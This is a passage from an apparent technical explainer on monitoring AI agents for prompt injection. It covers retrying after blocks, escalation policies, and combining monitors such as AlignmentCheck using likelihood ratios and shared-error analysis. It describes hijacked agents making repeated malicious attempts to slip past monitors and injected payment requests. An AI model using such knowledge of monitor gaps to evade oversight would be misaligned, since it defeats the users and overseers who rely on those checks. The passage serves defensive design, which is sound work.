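Letting a blocked agent try again also gives the attack another chance. If a monitor catches 90% of malicious actions and a hijacked agent makes four independent attempts, at least one gets through 34% of the time. An agent that learns why the monitor objected may abandon the attacker's goal, as agents often did in Ning and colleagues' live tests. It still makes sense to limit the number of attempts, and to record every block because otherwise nobody learns of the attack.

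The response to an alarm can also depend on what happens next. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond to signals, because acting on every signal is expensive when few users are attackers, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. A monitor for agents could similarly respond to a weak alarm by watching the session more closely, and involve the user only if the agent then tries to do something irreversible.

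### Combining signals

Two weak alarms can add up to a strong one, provided they don't make the same mistakes. If two monitors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

real alarms : false alarms = (*π* : (1 − *π*)) × *R*₁/*F*₁ × *R*₂/*F*₂.

On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck's likelihood ratio (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) was 0.883/0.038, or about 23, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.900/0.173, or about 5.2, with the open Llama model. If the two models' errors were independent, an alarm from both would have a likelihood ratio of about 121. At a base rate of 2%, requiring both alarms would raise precision from 32% for Claude alone to 71%.

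But both versions apply the same instructions to the same record of the agent's actions. If the user asks for a payment in unusual terms, both may misunderstand the request. Abbasi and colleagues found that the two versions agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two fairly accurate monitors would often agree even if their errors were independent, but the published error rates would then give a kappa of only about 0.4, so the two versions share many of their errors.

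The second monitor's likelihood ratio has to take this overlap into account. The relevant rates are those among the cases in which the first monitor has already raised an alarm:

P(second alarm | first alarm, attack) / P(second alarm | first alarm, harmless).

Suppose the Llama version flags 95% of the attacks that Claude caught and half of the harmless runs that Claude wrongly flagged. (Both figures are invented, because the published results don't include them.) The Llama version's alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, instead of 5.2.

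| Alarm | Likelihood ratio of the second monitor | Precision at a 2% base rate | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | – | 32% | 0.2% |
| Both, with independent errors | 5.2 | 71% | 1.2% |
| Both, with overlapping errors | 1.9 | 47% | 0.4% |
| Both, with Llama always repeating Claude's alarms | 1 | 32% | 0.2% |

Independence matters even more when attacks are very rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the combined likelihood ratio must be about 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real. Three monitors as good as the Claude version would be enough if their errors were independent, because 23 × 23 × 23 is about 12,000. Requiring all three to agree would lower recall from 88% to 69%. Three models that read the same text would also lose some recall but gain much less precision.

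Designers should therefore look for signals that detect the same attack but have different innocent triggers. When an injection makes the agent pay a £900 deposit, AlignmentCheck may flag the payment because the user never asked for it, and the bank's records show that the user has never paid this account before. Paying a new plumber would trigger the second signal but not necessarily the first, and an oddly worded request would do the reverse. The attacker's text can't change the bank's records, so the second signal remains even if the text fools the model.

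Adding a check of the screen would not strengthen this alarm. PUSV, which cancels a click if the screen has changed, is largely independent of the other two signals. But an injected request for a deposit doesn't make the screen more likely to change at the moment of the click, so PUSV's likelihood ratio for this attack is about 1. Raising an alarm whenever any one of the three signals appears can catch a wider range of attacks, but the user also gets the false alarms of all three.
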